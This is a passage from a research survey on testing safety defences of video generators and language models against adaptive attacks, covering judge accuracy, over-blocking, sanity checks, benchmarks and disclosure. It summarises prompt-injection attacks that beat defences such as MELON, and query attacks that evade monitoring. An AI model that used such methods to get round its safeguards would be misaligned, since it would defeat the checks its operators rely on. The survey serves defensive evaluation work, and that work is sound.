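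The evidence on how well automatic judges match people is mixed. *T2VSafetyBench* (Miao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4's verdicts on sampled frames with those of volunteers who watched complete videos. The correlation averaged 0.826 and ranged from 0.602 for disturbing content to 0.889 for content that emerges over time. But correlation shows only that two sets of ratings rise and fall together. For political content from Stable Video Diffusion, an open model, GPT-4 called 70.2 per cent of videos unsafe and people 49.6 per cent. For disturbing content from another generator, the figures were 73.4 and 97.8 per cent. A judge can therefore overcount or undercount unsafe videos, depending on the subject, so testers should measure s and f for each subject.

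### Over-blocking and quality at the same setting

Safety figures mean little without a measure of over-blocking, which is how often the defence refuses or spoils harmless requests. A system that returned a blank screen for every request would never produce anything unsafe. Most requests to an ordinary service are harmless, so even a low error rate can affect many of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are forbidden, and a defence stops 99 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the rest. It blocks 99 forbidden requests and 495 harmless ones, so five out of six blocks are mistakes.

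The harmless requests should include some that are close to what the method is meant to block, such as an intact vase or a painting by one of Van Gogh's contemporaries. Quality scores for video should cover motion and how well the clip matches the prompt, as well as the look of individual frames. Without a motion score, a method could appear to work when its clips are safe only because nothing in them moves, including the vase that was supposed to fall.

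All these figures have to come from the same setting of the defence. Otherwise designers could report a safety score from a strong setting and a quality score from a mild one, a combination no user could get. A strong setting can greatly reduce quality. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, learned embeddings recovered the erased concept in only 6.3 per cent of images from STEREO, a heavily hardened model, compared with 71.2 per cent from UCE. But a classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52.8 per cent of STEREO's images, compared with 75.0 per cent of UCE's.

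### Checks that the attack is working

Every test should include two sanity checks. First, an adaptive attack should do at least as well as a static one, because an attacker who knows about the defence can always submit the static attack's prompts unchanged. Second, a larger attack budget should never reduce success, apart from chance variation, because the attacker can stop early. Athalye and colleagues use the same logic in their warning signs of gradient masking.

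Testers can pass the first check by including the static prompts and the plain requests among the attacker's options. If the adaptive search then does not improve on them, it was probably too weak to support any claim. The REINS results would have been a warning sign under this test.

A poor search can still pass the budget check if testers count every success found so far, because that total cannot fall. They should instead generate new clips with fresh noise from the best input found at each budget. A success rate that falls as the budget grows would then suggest that the search is relying on lucky noise or is stuck.

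Another control is to run the same attack with the defence's strength set to zero, and then to a weak value. *AEGIS* does not report this control. If the attack fails even at zero, its failure at higher strengths is not evidence that the defence works.

### What existing video benchmarks measure

T2VSafetyBench, the most widely used video benchmark in these studies, measures how often a generator produces unsafe videos from a fixed list of prompts. *SafeGen-Bench* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers generators that take a starting image along with the prompt. In many of its pairs, the image and the prompt are each harmless alone but produce an unsafe video together.

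| | T2VSafetyBench | SafeGen-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | 4,400 prompts | 392 pairs of a picture and a prompt |
| Attacks | 845 of the prompts, from attacks on image generators | Translation into Chinese and Ring-A-Bell, on two categories |
| Automatic judge | GPT-4, one frame per second | GPT-4o, several frames |
| Human check of the judge | 60 volunteers | Relies on earlier research |
| Video quality | Not scored | Scored automatically |
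| Harmless requests | None | None |
| Attacks adapted to a defence | None | None |

Both benchmarks are useful for comparing how generators respond to ordinary misuse, and they cover much more than nudity. In SafeGen-Bench, common filters that examined only the text or only the picture failed about 80 per cent of the time across seven of its ten categories. But neither benchmark measures how well a defence would hold up against an attacker who studies it, or how many harmless requests it would spoil.

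T2VSafetyBench also mixes ordinary requests with prompts that attack methods had already altered. Chen and colleagues considered this mix unsuitable for comparing attacks, so they kept only natural-language prompts and chose 50 from each category. If no attack succeeded on a category's 50 prompts, the true success rate could still be 5.8 per cent.

Weak generators can look safe on these tests. For content that emerges over time, GPT-4 labelled 81.3 per cent of one generator's videos unsafe, but only 2.7 to 10.1 per cent of videos from each of the other three. Miao and colleagues attribute the low figures to the three models' limited ability to show continuous action. Testers should therefore compare the same generator with and without the defence, and repeat the test when a better generator arrives.

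SafeGen-Bench's attack results show why its quality scores matter. Ma and colleagues tried two attacks on three open models in two categories, giving 12 comparisons with the original prompts. The attacks lowered the unsafety score in ten comparisons and raised it in the other two, which were also the only two in which video quality rose. The models evidently struggled to follow the altered prompts, so the lower scores are not evidence of robustness. The attacks also fail the first sanity check, because an attacker would have done better with the original prompts in most cases.

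### What language-model testing adds

Developers of language models have gone further with adaptive testing. Google's team continuously runs automated attacks against past, current and future versions of Gemini, and reports the number of queries with each success rate. The attacks optimise a prompt injection on one set of simulated conversations and measure it on another, which shows whether it works beyond the cases it was tuned on. A video tester could do the same for an attack meant to work across many requests.

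Nasr and colleagues held an online competition with more than 500 participants, whose attacks together succeeded in every scenario in a selected comparison, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. They recommend that designers try to break their own defences by hand and make it easy for others to try. People might be particularly good at attacking video defences, because it takes imagination to invent a scene that implies an event without naming it.

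Knowing how the defence worked also helped attackers. MELON looks for hostile instructions by running the model a second time with a different task. An automated search beat it in 76 per cent of cases without information about how the defence worked, and in 95 per cent with full information. The lower figure would have been enough to reject MELON, but a stronger defence could pass the test without that information and fail with it.

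Some defences perform better than others under adaptive attack, so a good test can show designers which ones are worth developing further. In one of Google's scenarios, a simple warning placed after the untrusted material limited the strongest attack's success rate to 10.8 per cent on Gemini 2.0, and combining the warning with Gemini 2.5's extra training reduced this to 6.2 per cent.

Software could check exactly whether Google's attacks succeeded, because an attack counted only if the model carried out a specific action with the right private data. Whether a clip imitates Van Gogh is a matter of judgement, so video tests need more human labour even if the attacks are equally good.

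### Are white-box tests realistic for hosted services?

The success rate of a white-box attack may exaggerate the risk to a closed service, because outsiders cannot read the service's weights or compute gradients. The attack may rely on something no customer can do, such as inserting an embedding directly.

Hiding the model doesn't make a service safe. In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) studied attackers of image classifiers who see only the final label. They note that such attacks can match white-box ones if the attacker has enough queries. They consider monitoring for suspicious series of queries a necessary addition to a hardened model, but found it insufficient because attacks that adapted to the monitoring could evade it. Systems that link queries by account or network address also depend on attackers not working together.

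These experiments involved small changes to photographs, so they do not show how many queries an attack on a video service would take. An operator can find out by testing the complete service, with its monitoring and query limits in place. The evidence should match the claim:

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| Safer for ordinary users | Plain requests, including harmless ones |
| Blocks known attacks | Named static attack sets |
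| Resists people who can only query the service | Adaptive black-box attacks, with the number of queries and the feedback given |
| Resists people who can read the whole system but change only its inputs | Adaptive white-box attacks on every permitted input |

Each claim is worth making if it is true. A designer who can run only the first two tests can still publish a useful defence, but it is a mistake to call that defence robust without specifying which attackers it resists.

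### Does attacking a video sampler cost too much?

Computing a gradient through every step of a video generator takes a lot of memory and time. Testers can reduce both by running the attack search on shorter, smaller clips. In Wan's compressed format, an 81-frame clip at 1280 by 720 pixels has 21 × 160 × 90 positions, or 302,400. A 17-frame clip at half the height and width has 5 × 80 × 45, or 18,000, about 17 times fewer. The part of the transformer's work that compares every position with every other shrinks by the square of that ratio, or roughly 280 times.

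A success on a short clip should count only if the same input works at full size. Short clips are unsuitable for events that take time to develop, so some of the search has to use longer clips. A real attacker could take similar shortcuts, as Cao and colleagues did with single frames.

Adaptive attacks do not always need gradients. Nasr and colleagues found gradients unreliable for language models and generally recommend searching directly over text. Google's most efficient method usually needed no more than a few thousand queries, and a highly successful attack on Gemini 2.0 cost less than $10. Testing video takes more computation but is still practical. A test with 50 requests and 200 clips for each needs 10,000 clips. If each clip takes a minute on one processor, the test takes about a week on one processor or less than a day on eight.

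If a thorough white-box attack is still too expensive, the designers can make a narrower claim. Attackers may have more computing power than academic testers, and computing tends to get cheaper, so a test that stopped for lack of money is weak evidence of how far an attacker would go.

### Does publishing attacks help abusers?

Publishing a working attack on a deployed service can help people misuse it until the operator responds. The risk is smaller for an open model, because its users can already switch the defence off. But Nasr and colleagues argue that without public attacks, developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work.

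Much of the research can use harmless targets. Lu and colleagues tested erasure on ten kinds of object and three art styles, which was enough to show that methods that withstood one attack could fail under another. A video defence could suppress broken vases or Van Gogh's brushwork, and other groups could then attack it, publish everything and show the clips to reviewers without distressing them. Miao and colleagues, by contrast, had to warn their volunteers about upsetting material, give them regular breaks and let them withdraw at any time.

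Results for vases may not carry over to the content a defence is meant to stop. SAFREE, for instance, reduced sexual content in videos far more than it reduced racist content. Designers still need a smaller test on the real categories, which trained reviewers can run in private. The published report can give the threat model, the type of attack, the budget and the success rates without including the prompts.

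Researchers have controlled the release of attacks before. Miao and colleagues share their attack prompts only on request and for research. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing, offered them code or examples to verify the results, and later released their code. Testers of a hosted video service could tell the operator first, allow time for a repair, and give the working inputs only to researchers who need to reproduce the result.
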